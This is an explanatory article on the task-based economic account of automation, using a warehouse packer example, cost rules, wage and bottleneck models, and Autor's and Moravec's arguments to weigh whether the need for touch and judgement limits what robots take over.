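# Which work can robots take over? The task-based account of automation, and whether the need for touch or judgement marks its limit

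## What does the task-based account say, and what is the argument about touch and judgement?

The task-based account of automation is an approach in labour economics in which a job is a bundle of tasks, and machines take over the tasks they can do more cheaply than people. Economists developed it to explain how computers and industrial machinery changed wages and employment, and they now apply it to robots and artificial intelligence. Many writers also predict that work that needs a fine sense of touch, or judgement about what to do, will stay with people, and that the amount of such work therefore shows roughly where automation will stop.

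### One job, twelve tasks

About 659,600 people in the United States worked as hand packers in 2022, for a median wage of $15.83 an hour. O*NET OnLine's *Packers and Packagers, Hand*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, lists twelve tasks for them. Packers fetch, sort, weigh, count and inspect goods, and remove defective ones. They assemble, pad, fill, seal and label cartons. They also load packaging machines, record order details, clean the work area and carry packages to customers' cars.

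These tasks make different demands on a machine. A scale can weigh and count, and a program can record the order, without a robot. Carrying a package to a car means crossing a car park full of moving people and finding the right vehicle. Whether a machine can fill the carton depends on the contents, which might be identical bottles that arrive upright on a line or a mixed order with a bag of crisps and a tin of paint.

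So it is better to ask which of these tasks a robot can do than whether a robot can do the job. Someone can check which tasks a robot can do, and the answer is relevant to how many packers the warehouse will hire. Whether a robot can do the job is a poor question because the answer would be "no" even if machines did eleven of the twelve tasks and the warehouse needed far fewer packers as a result.

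In this literature, a task is a unit of work activity that produces output, such as sealing a carton. A skill is a capability that a worker applies to tasks. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for an employer, and an occupation is a group of jobs with similar bundles. People can easily mistake a skill that workers use for one that the task requires. O*NET lists manual dexterity among a packer's abilities, but it lists abilities by occupation, not by task. The list doesn't show whether filling a carton requires a sense of touch or whether people use touch simply because they have it.

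A robot is a physical machine that senses and acts. It is autonomous when it does so without a fixed script or a remote operator. Most industrial robots are not autonomous in this sense, as Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI. Their example is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A count of industrial robots therefore doesn't measure what autonomous robots can do.

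### Why economists turned to tasks

Earlier research divided workers into skilled and unskilled, largely by education, and assumed that technology made one group or the other more productive. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) explain in *Tasks at work* that in standard models of this kind, technology that favours skilled workers always raises the real wages of low-skill workers too, even while inequality grows. But in the United States, the real wages of less-educated workers stagnated or fell.

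A task-based model allows for that outcome because a machine can take over the tasks that a group of workers earned its living by doing. The economist Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. Autor, Levy and Murnane then applied the idea to the study of inequality in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a 2001 working paper that became a journal article in 2003. They reasoned that computers, which carry out explicit rules, would replace people in tasks that follow such rules and help people in tasks that call for problem-solving. They tested this on data about job requirements from 1960 to 1998. More than half of the shift in labour demand that they traced to computers came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would not have shown.

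Acemoglu and colleagues define automation as new equipment, robots, software or algorithms taking over tasks that workers used to perform. A better drill is not automation by this definition, because the worker still does the drilling. Technology can also create new tasks. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 by the economics team at the AI company Anthropic, uses the same categories. It treats every job as a bundle of tasks that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or creates.

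### Doing a task, getting the task, ending the job

People discussing automation often confuse three separate claims: that a robot can pack a carton, that the warehouse will use a robot to pack it, and that the packer will be out of work. The evidence for one can be strong even when the evidence for the next is weak.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, or 34% of all working hours. For packing work the share is 97%, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. "Can" has a broad meaning here that includes both robots that cope with a public road and robots that work only on a line designed around them.

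Robots may not be used for a task even when they can do it. Anthropic found them cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. A gap between what a technology can do and how much it is used appears even with software that costs far less to try than a robot. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about their use of AI that produces text, images or code. They compared the answers with exposure scores, which estimate how far a technology could do or affect the tasks of an occupation. The scores explained some of the variation in adoption, but far from all of it. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used the technology, so people doing nearly the same work made different choices.

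Displacement means that workers lose tasks to machines, which may or may not reduce employment. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. Where a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. Where new tasks added 10% to a group's work, relative wages rose by 8.5% and hours by 26%. Losing tasks hurts workers, but the outcome also depends on the new tasks they gain.

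The effect of automation also depends on which tasks are automated. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) describes a talk in which the economist David Autor compares a crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Both prevent collisions. Automation has greatly changed the controller's tools but has not changed the guard's work, yet the controller could do the guard's job and the guard could not do the controller's. An exposure score does not measure that difference in expertise.

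Some of the bodies that publish exposure scores warn against reading them as forecasts. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cautioned that its AI exposure categories do not separate automation from augmentation, and do not predict employment, wages or the replacement of workers. By Anthropic's measure, robots could do almost all of the work of hand packers, but the bureau projected little or no change in their employment from 2022 to 2032.

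### The argument about touch and judgement

People who predict that robots will not take over work that needs touch or judgement seldom write out their argument in full. The argument is as follows.

1. Machines take over the tasks that they can perform.
2. Machines cannot perform tasks that need fine touch or judgement.
3. So tasks that need fine touch or judgement stay with people.
4. So the share of such tasks in a job, or in an economy, predicts how far displacement will go.

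Judgement here means deciding what to do where no explicit rule settles it, which includes weighing what matters.

Two recent papers defend the part of the argument about touch. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026), a paper on where factories locate, names food processing, textiles, pharmaceutical packaging and precision assembly as industries that depend on combining touch with sight. Workers in them judge ripeness, handle limp fabric and push connectors into place without breaking them. The paper argues that these industries cluster in low-wage countries because the touch they require "has resisted automation". *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) makes a broader claim, that "physical and sensorimotor" work, which needs a body and skilled hands, is one type of human comparative advantage.

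The clustering of sewing and food work in low-wage countries is limited evidence that machines can't do this work, because factories would also gather there if capable machines existed but cost more than local workers. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether a machine could do the sewing at any price.

The argument's opening premise leaves out cost. In the task-based account, a task goes to a machine when the machine can do it more cheaply than a person, so being able to do it is necessary but not enough. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, people still do most of the tasks that robots can perform, and the need for touch is not the reason. A defender could reasonably reply that machines will get cheaper, and that people will then be left with the tasks that need touch and judgement. But that makes it an argument about the long run, which gives little help in predicting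 the next ten years.

The word "cannot" in the premise about touch and judgement is also ambiguous. It could mean that no machine will ever do such tasks, or that today's machines do not. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* takes the second view, since it considers what happens to these industries as robots' sense of touch improves. By Anthropic's estimate, the amount of physical work that is beyond robots has been shrinking by about 2% a year. If touch is only hard for now, the share of tasks that depend on it is a much better guide to the present limit of automation than to the eventual one.

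Another problem with the step to "stay with people" is that a firm can change a task so that it no longer needs the touch or judgement people brought to it. A warehouse that accepts only rigid boxes of a few standard sizes has removed most of the need to feel for a fragile item. A machine may also get the same result in another way. *Tactile Robotics* (2025), a history of robot touch, reports that industry still uses touch sensors very little, and that engineers have partly solved inspection and picking with cameras or with sensors that measure force at a robot's joints or wrist. It also reports that assembly remains unsolved, which gives some support to the idea that touch is a real obstacle.

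### Three demands inside "sensing"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating touch, perception and judgement as one thing. A task is sensing-dependent if its success depends on reading the physical situation by touch, sight or hearing while acting. Such a task can have three requirements, and a packer meets all of them in an ordinary shift.

- **Feeling contact.** A bag of crisps starts to slip, and the packer tightens the grip enough to hold it without crushing what is inside.
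- **Perceiving a changing scene.** Goods arrive in no fixed order, a colleague reaches across the bench, and a carton is not where it was a moment ago.
- **Deciding what the sensed facts call for.** A tin has a dent. The packer can see and feel the dent perfectly well and must still choose whether to ship the tin, swap it or ask someone.

O*NET puts noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it in separate categories. Its entry for packers lists "problem sensitivity" as an ability, defined as recognising that something is wrong, without solving the problem. The entry lists solving problems and making decisions as a work activity.

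How hard each of these demands is for a robot depends on the demand and the setting. Rivière and Denain describe Vulcan, an Amazon robot that picks goods of varying fragility from storage shelves and adjusts its grip to suit them. It works in a zone that people do not enter, so its surroundings change little, and it calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Delivery robots, by contrast, find their way through city streets but handle almost nothing. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence put a key in a lock and turned it without force sensing, but it took about five times as long as a person and was not shown working on other locks. Some robot makers now leave the deciding to general-purpose language models, which are developed separately from grippers and sensors. Progress on one of the three demands therefore need not bring progress on the others, and a forecast that treats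 them as one will be wrong about at least some tasks.

### What would count for and against the prediction

The argument would gain support if robots did worse on tasks that need touch than on otherwise similar tasks, with equally orderly workplaces and objects that vary as much. It would gain further support if robots that failed at a task began to succeed once engineers gave them a better sense of touch. For judgement, the evidence would be machines that perceive a situation correctly but still choose badly, even with more data and larger models. If the argument is right, the tasks that people lose over time should mostly be ones that need little touch or judgement.

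Evidence against the argument about touch and judgement would include robots that do supposedly touch-dependent work by sight alone, and tasks that need neither touch nor judgement but stay with people because of cost, regulation or an untidy workplace. Evidence that some other capability explains more of what robots can and cannot do would also count against it. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) reports a result of this kind. Its index combines several robot capabilities, and the researchers removed each in turn to measure how much it contributed to exposure. Touch and force sensing contributed least, while physical collaboration with people, movement over terrain, grasping, and reasoning about tasks contributed most. However, the method treats capabilities as separable, and the researchers acknowledge that the index cannot represent a task that needs several at once. Grasping a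 ripe peach is such a task, so the index may attribute some of the importance of touch to grasping.

Any fair test also needs a measure, independent of how robots perform, of how much touch or judgement a task requires. Otherwise "fine touch" just means whatever robots cannot yet do, and the prediction cannot fail. Good measures are scarce. In O*NET's survey, for example, 57% of packers said they used their hands "to handle, control, or feel" things continually or almost continually, but the question does not separate feeling from handling.

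The size of the unit also matters. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* used language models to score all 19,281 tasks in O*NET twice, once as wholes and once subtask by subtask. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was 32.6 for whole tasks and 47.1 for subtasks. With GPT-5.6-luna, the two results were only two points apart.

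## How does the model decide which tasks go to machines?

In the task model, whether a task goes to a machine depends on what a machine and a worker would each cost for the same amount of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, combined the automation of existing tasks with the creation of new ones in a single model. Acemoglu and colleagues have since extended it to many groups of workers and many industries.

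### The cost rule

In the model, an economy makes one final good by completing a large number of tasks. Within any one task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so a firm has no reason to mix them and uses whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a simple version of the rule. A machine gets task x when

r / ψₖ(x) ≤ w / ψₗ(x)

Here r is the hourly cost of a machine and w is the hourly wage. The letter ψ (psi) stands for productivity, so ψₖ(x) is how much of task x a machine completes in an hour, and ψₗ(x) is how much a worker completes. The subscript k stands for capital, which includes robots and software, and l stands for labour. Each side of the rule is therefore the cost of completing one unit of the task. If a machine can't do the task, ψₖ(x) is zero, the machine's cost per unit is infinite, and the task stays with people.

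Acemoglu and colleagues give each group of workers its own wage and its own productivity in each task, and each task goes to whichever group or machine can do it most cheaply. They include the price of machines in ψₖ(x), so a robot becoming cheaper has the same effect in their model as a robot becoming faster.

The rule can be rearranged so that the machine gets the task when ψₖ/ψₗ is at least r/w, which means the machine doesn't have to be better than the worker. If a robot costs $12 an hour and a worker costs $20, r/w is 0.6, and the robot gets any task that it does at least 60% as fast as the worker.

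### A warehouse example

Suppose a certain volume of orders takes 100 hours of work at $20 an hour, and the warehouse can rent robots for $12 an hour, including maintenance. "Exceptions" are orders that go wrong, such as those with a damaged item or a missing label.

| Task | Worker's hours | Robot's speed (worker = 1) | Robot's cost per human-equivalent hour | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
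| Carrying | 30 | 1.5 | $8 | Robot |
| Scanning | 10 | 4 | $3 | Robot |
| Sorting boxes | 20 | 0.8 | $15 | Robot |
| Packing soft goods | 30 | 0.2 | $60 | Worker |
| Exceptions | 10 | 0 | Cannot do it | Worker |

Robots take over 60 of the 100 hours at a cost of $570, and people keep the other 40, which cost $800. The total cost falls 31.5%, from $2,000 to $1,370. The robot does the sorting even though it is slower than a person.

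Packing and handling exceptions stay with people for different reasons. The robot can pack soft goods, but at three times the cost of a worker, so cheaper robots could eventually take over that task. A lower price wouldn't change who handles exceptions, because the robot can't do that work.

Each batch of orders now needs 40 hours of human work instead of 100, so the warehouse must handle 2.5 times as many orders to keep the same number of people busy. Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the price falls in line with costs, to 0.685 of its old level, the elasticity ε must satisfy 0.685^(−ε) = 2.5, so it must be about 2.4, which is a demanding condition. With an elasticity of 1, orders would grow by 46% and human hours would still fall by about 42%.

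The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives a more optimistic rule of thumb, that firms hire more people whenever the elasticity is above 1. This is correct if the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed per unit, which would happen here only if the robots were free. Labour per order falls by 60%, but the price falls by only 31.5% because the robots cost $570. The more expensive the machines are, the more strongly demand has to respond to save the jobs.

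### Displacement and productivity

The warehouse example holds the wage at $20. In the full model, wages change as well. Leaving out technologies that make a group better at every task, the wage of a group of workers is

w = (Γ × y / ℓ)^(1/λ)

where y is the economy's output, ℓ is the number of workers in the group and Γ (gamma) is the group's task share, which is roughly the portion of all tasks that it performs. The symbol λ (lambda) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It measures how easily an economy can make do with more of one task and less of another. When λ is below 1, tasks are complements: more carrying is of little use without more packing. Acemoglu and colleagues set λ at 0.5, a value estimated from Danish manufacturing.

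For small changes, with the number of workers fixed, the equation becomes

% change in wage = (1/λ) × (% change in output − % of the group's tasks lost)

The loss of tasks, called the displacement effect, pulls the group's wage down. The growth in output, called the productivity effect, raises wages for everyone because demand for every task grows with the economy, including demand for the tasks that people still do.

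Take an economy in which workers receive two-thirds of national income and one group of them receives a fifth. Machines take over 10% of that group's tasks and do them 30% more cheaply, a saving that Acemoglu and colleagues assume based on estimates for industrial robots. Productivity across the economy rises by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6%. Output rises more, by about 3.5%, because it includes the new machines. With λ at 0.5, the group's wage falls by about 13% and everyone else's rises by about 7%.

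Average wages rise in this example, as they always do in the model. That result depends on three assumptions that Acemoglu and colleagues state: markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, and firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant price. If machines were scarce, their owners would keep some of the gain.

The size of the cost saving also matters. Suppose the warehouse robot sorted boxes for $19.50 per human-equivalent hour instead of $15. The firm would still switch, and workers would still lose 20 hours, but the saving on sorting would be $10 instead of $100. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation" because it displaces as many people as a far more productive machine would but adds almost nothing to output.

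Labour's share of national income falls whenever machines take over tasks. In the economy described above, it falls from 66.7% to 65%. In the warehouse, wages fall from 100% to 58% of the cost.

### Ripple effects

Workers displaced by robots compete for other tasks, which lowers other workers' wages too. If packers lose carrying and sorting to robots, their pay falls relative to that of other workers, and some shops find it cheaper to have former packers stock shelves. The shelf stockers' pay then falls, and they compete for other workers' tasks in turn. Acemoglu and colleagues add up all of these rounds in what they call a propagation matrix, a table that records how far a fall in demand for each group of workers lowers the wage of every other group. This matrix replaces 1/λ in the wage equation.

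The group that machines displace bears an estimated 45% of the shock, and other groups absorb the rest. Automation lowered the real wages of American workers with only a high school education by an estimated 4.3% between 1980 and 2016. Without this spillover to other groups, the loss would have been an estimated 10.1%. A group can also be worse off even if machines have taken none of its tasks, because it competes for work with people whom machines have displaced.

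In this model, a group's real wage therefore falls only if the displacement mainly affects that group, its workers have trouble moving into other groups' tasks, and the cost saving is limited. If workers could move freely between tasks, they would share both the loss and the gain, and all wages would rise.

### New tasks

The creation of new tasks has the opposite effect to automation. Acemoglu and colleagues call it reinstatement, because it returns workers to tasks they can do more cheaply than machines. For example, radiology became an occupation because of X-ray machines, and smartphones with satellite positioning made app-based delivery work possible. In the wage equation, new tasks increase a group's task share, which automation reduces. They also raise labour's share of income.

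This is different from "augmentation", which gives workers better tools for the tasks they already have and can lower their pay. A device that lets packers pack twice as fast makes packing abundant. If the rest of the economy has no use for that much packing, its price can fall by more than the packers' output rises. In the basic version of the model without ripples, most of the benefit then goes to other workers.

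The benefit from new tasks depends partly on how economists write the equation. When tasks are complements, a longer list of required tasks can reduce output because there are more possible bottlenecks. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that firms reorganise the whole production process when a new task appears. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and count inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Their version leaves out reinstatement, one of the more hopeful parts of the theory.

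### Bottlenecks and weak links

Once robots have taken over carrying, scanning and sorting, boxes arrive at the packing bench faster than people can fill them. Packing then limits how much the warehouse can ship. An extra hour of human work added a hundredth of a batch of orders before the robots came, but adds a fortieth once there are enough robots. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes Autor's 2015 statement of the general point: "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it".

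Jones and Tonetti apply this idea to the whole economy. They call the tasks "weak links", because total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows, however plentiful the others become. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of national income while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

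where σ (sigma) is their symbol for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ at 0.3 and consider the case in which AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output rises by less than a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ, though. At 0.5, the value that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are well below 1, and in their model that elasticity is an upper limit for σ.

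An economy therefore gains more from extending machines to new tasks than from perfecting the machines it already has. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated and when, and they rightly call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improve faster than workers by at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but that lower limit drops to 0.1 if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's figures imply.

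In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) look at bottlenecks inside a single job. The O-ring is the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 theory of production after it. In an O-ring model, output is the quality of every task multiplied together, so halving the quality of one task halves output.

A worker in this model has h hours to divide among n tasks and achieves quality a × h/n in each, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines take over k of the tasks at quality θ (theta), the worker can spread the same hours over the n − k that remain. Output changes from

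(a × h/n)^n to θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

In a job with two tasks, automating one lets the worker spend twice as long on the other and double its quality. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Output therefore rises as long as the machine is more than half as good at its task as the worker was. If machines take three tasks out of five, they need to be a little over 54% as good.

The calculation assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. This is plausible for a consultant preparing advice, but a packer who takes twice as long to fold a jumper doesn't produce a parcel worth twice as much. For most warehouse work, the gain from automating nearby tasks probably comes from handling more orders rather than handling each one better.

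### When tasks depend on each other

The O-ring model also weakens the cost rule, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may adopt machines for several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

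Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, reach a related result for tasks done in sequence. A firm may automate a step that a person could do more cheaply if the steps on either side are already automated. In the warehouse, for example, a robot that sorted boxes for $21 per human-equivalent hour would fail the cost rule by a dollar. The firm might still use it to avoid passing every box from a machine to a person and back.

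Dependence between tasks can also delay automation. *Workflows and Automation* considers tasks that teach workers something they need for other tasks. Automating the first few may raise output only a little, because people keep doing them to stay good at the rest. An inspector who never handles ordinary goods, for example, may get worse at noticing unusual ones.

The newsletter aleximas uses the O-ring model to warn warehouse workers about automation. A firm that automates one task out of twenty still has to pay a worker, but automating the last remaining task saves the whole wage. Firms therefore have most reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks, and the newsletter names trucking and warehousing as examples. One reader commented that workers in complex jobs might become more and more valuable until machines suddenly replaced them. However, the argument depends on how many separate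 obstacles a job presents to a machine, which a list of tasks doesn't measure. aleximas says a management consultant has seven or eight tasks, while O*NET lists twelve for a hand packer.

### Who gets the gain?

A bottleneck makes human work more valuable, but the worker doesn't necessarily receive the extra value. If the warehouse could still charge $2,000 per batch after automating, it would have $1,430 left after paying for the robots, or $35.75 for each of the 40 hours that people work, compared with the $20 wage. If rival warehouses buy the same robots and the price falls to $1,370, only $20 an hour is left and customers receive the entire gain.

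Workers get a share if few people can do the remaining tasks and demand is strong enough for firms to compete to hire them. Even then, the cost rule limits their pay. Packers of soft goods can't earn more than $60 an hour for long, because above that wage the robot is cheaper. Only the people who handle exceptions have no such limit.

Automation can also change who is able to do a job. According to work by Autor and Neil Thompson, described in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, if machines remove the easy parts of a job, fewer people are qualified for what is left, and wages can rise while employment falls. If they remove the hardest part, more people qualify, and employment can rise while wages fall. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) similarly finds that changes in a job's pay follow changes in its most expert task. In the warehouse, the effect on wages and employment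 would depend largely on whether the firm kept exceptions and packing in one job or gave the exceptions to a few trained people and let anyone do the packing.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that firms target automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere, which makes the wage losses larger. Suppose a unionised warehouse pays $25 an hour to people who could earn $20 in other jobs. A robot that costs $22 an hour saves the firm $3 an hour, but it uses $22 of resources to replace labour that would be worth $20 elsewhere.

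The gain from bottlenecks may not last, either, because it depends on labour being scarce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy with a fixed amount of capital. At first, automation benefits workers almost exclusively, because labour is scarce and machines free people for the tasks that only they can do. As machines take over more tasks, total wages peak and then decline while output keeps growing. In an illustration with equal amounts of capital and labour, workers have lost their scarcity advantage by the time half of all tasks are automated.

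### What the model leaves to engineers

The cost rule requires a value of ψₖ(x) for every task, and the model takes those values as given. Acemoglu and colleagues represent a new automation technology as a jump in ψₖ from zero to a positive number, without explaining why the jump happens in one task and not in another. In the lecture slides *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, Gans (2025) lists "Robots can do any task" as a premise of models of this type and objects that the approach leaves out what AI can do. If the robot speeds for scanning and for packing soft goods in the warehouse table were swapped, the same equations would assign the packing to robots and the scanning to people.

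Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can perform. They do this to guarantee that the model has a single, well-behaved solution, and they note that weaker assumptions would also work but would complicate the mathematics. Because the existence of such tasks is assumed, the model is not evidence that they will always exist.

Some economists add assumptions about which tasks are hard for machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to start by automating the tasks at which human labour is most expensive. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Dexterity and vision, for example, are easy for people because of evolution. They present the assumption as a reasonable one that future research could test. Jones (2026), in *A.I.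 and Our Economic Future*, treats judgement as a weak link because people must still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion at great speed.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) partly explains machine productivity by making it depend on accumulated data. The course of automation in the model then depends on how far data from one task help machines with others, which for robots is again an engineering question.

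Past economic growth is unlikely to show whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti simulate futures in which machines eventually do every task and futures in which about 3% of tasks stay human forever. When they assume that automation continues at its historical pace, growth is practically the same in both for the next 75 years. The claim that touch and judgement mark the limit of automation means that ψₖ will stay at zero, or too low to matter, in the tasks that need them. Economists can work out what would follow if that were true, but the evidence for it has to come from what machines can do in those tasks.

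## Why were touch and judgement expected to stay human, and how did the forecasts fare?

To use the cost rule, economists have to estimate which tasks machines can do. For years many of them relied on the idea that a computer can do a task only if people can write down the rules for it. This idea reached labour economics mainly through a 2003 study by Autor, Levy and Murnane, and other writers have since used it to predict that work requiring touch or judgement will stay with people. Autor and colleagues were more cautious, describing the need for explicit instructions as a limit "at present" and writing that tasks demanding creativity or general problem-solving "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization".

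### Four kinds of task

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them. They also separate manual tasks from cognitive ones, which involve analysing information or dealing with people. They made a prediction about computers for each of the four combinations.

| Kind of task | Examples | Predicted effect of computers |
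|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's | Computers replace workers on a large scale |
| Routine manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Computers replace workers on a large scale |
| Nonroutine cognitive | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others | Computers make workers much more productive |
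| Nonroutine manual | Janitorial work, truck driving | Little effect in either direction |

This scheme does not treat touch as something that protects a job. Autor and colleagues measured routine manual work with a rating of finger dexterity, the ability to handle small objects quickly or accurately. Their examples include packing eggs and fruit, sewing fasteners onto clothes and attaching the hands to watch faces. They measured nonroutine manual work with a rating of how well a job requires people to coordinate eye, hand and foot, as in driving a bus, tending cattle or pruning trees. So they expected machines to take over delicate finger work if it was repetitive enough, and people to keep physical work where the surroundings vary. Ten years later, another influential forecast treated finger dexterity as a sign that a job would be hard to automate.

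Autor and colleagues also noted that a task can change category. If a firm controls the surroundings closely enough, it can often automate work that seems to need adaptable eyes and hands. They credited this point to the economist Herbert Simon, who made it in 1960.

### The test on American data

The test used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET. Government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations in it on 44 characteristics. Autor and colleagues matched the ratings for five of these characteristics to employment data for 1960 to 1998. They expressed each rating as a position in the 1960 distribution, so the average job in 1960 scored 50.

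Between 1970 and 1998 the average score for nonroutine analytic tasks rose by 6.8 points, and the score for nonroutine tasks involving other people rose by 11.5. The score for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points and the score for routine manual tasks by 4.3, though both had risen during the 1960s.

Computers appear to explain much of the change. Industries where routine tasks made up 10 percentage points more of the work in 1960 typically had about 13 percentage points more of their workers using computers by 1997, though the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation in adoption. The industries that adopted computers fastest also moved furthest from routine to nonroutine cognitive work in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. They showed no significant shift in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that they were continuing an older trend. Autor and colleagues calculated that their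 model could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998. Changes within occupations account for almost half of this effect in the published paper, compared with more than half in the working paper.

The evidence that computers replaced routine work is weaker for manual work than for office work. When Autor and colleagues compared industries decade by decade, the link between computer use and the decline of routine manual work was statistically clear only in the 1990s, although a broader set of ratings showed it in all three decades. They also found that, among occupations that examiners rated again between 1977 and 1991, those where computer use grew fastest showed no unusual fall in routine manual work.

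Nonroutine manual work declined in every decade, from a score of 50 in 1960 to 41.3 in 1998, and it declined fastest in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. Autor and colleagues' model predicted that computers would have little effect on these tasks, so they did not count the decline for or against the model and left the tasks out of their main industry comparisons. Their study is therefore good evidence that computers replaced people in rule-following work, but it did not test whether machines could do nonroutine physical work.

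Autor (2014) extended the record to 2012 in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs, many of them routine, fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Employment grew in professional and managerial jobs, and in cleaning, food service, personal care and security. This fits the four categories well, but low wages could also explain why employers still hire people to clean.

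### Polanyi's paradox

In the same paper, Autor named the reasoning behind the four categories Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver cannot fully explain how to drive, and a person who cracks an egg on the edge of a bowl cannot say exactly how hard to hit it. This makes such tasks hard to automate.

1. To automate a task, a programmer must state the steps that the machine is to follow.
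2. People cannot state the steps they follow in many everyday tasks.
3. So programmers cannot automate those tasks.

This argument applies equally to touch and judgement. People understand some tasks only tacitly, meaning that they can't explain how they do them. Autor's examples include cracking an egg, recognising a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. That may be why forecasts so often group touch and judgement together, although the two have little else in common.

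The second premise is hard to dispute. The first describes one way of building machines, and Autor discusses two ways around it.

Engineers can simplify the surroundings so that the difficult part of the task disappears, which Autor calls environmental control. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where each car arrives in the same position, but human technicians replace broken windscreens because every repair is a little different. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, built robots that slide under warehouse shelves and carry them to workers, who take out the goods and pack them. The robots never handle the goods, but the warehouse needs far less human dexterity because people no longer walk and climb among the shelves to find things. Autor points out that even cars depend on environmental control, since they work well only because people have paved so much land.

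Machine learning is the other way to get around the first premise. Suppose an engineer wants a computer to recognise chairs. A rule that requires legs and a back excludes many chairs, and a looser rule lets in tables. Instead of defining a chair, the engineer can give the computer a large collection of labelled pictures, from which it learns which features make an object likely to be a chair.

Autor doubted in 2014 that this would be enough. Something is a chair because somebody designed it for sitting on, and a program that compares shapes might have trouble inferring that purpose. Some researchers he mentions expected learning programs to do well on average but miss the most important exceptions. Others thought that more data and computing power would bring the programs to human level or beyond.

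### Moravec's paradox

Autor notes that computer scientists often call the same phenomenon Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In a 1991 essay, *The Universal Robot*, he estimated that average computers were roughly a million times better than people at arithmetic, about as good at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world. He grouped common sense with perception as something computers did badly.

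Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, attributes the difference to evolution. Animals spent hundreds of millions of years competing to find food and escape danger, so people inherit highly developed systems for seeing and moving. Arithmetic is a recent invention, and the brain is badly suited to it. When people do arithmetic, billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. Seeing feels easier than long division but takes far more computation.

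He estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by starting with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million regions of an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina's 10 million detections a second takes more than 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. He scaled this up by weight to the whole brain, which he called a "risky extrapolation", and got almost 100 million MIPS. By his estimate, the personal computers of 1999 had about a millionth of the power needed to do the work of a human brain.

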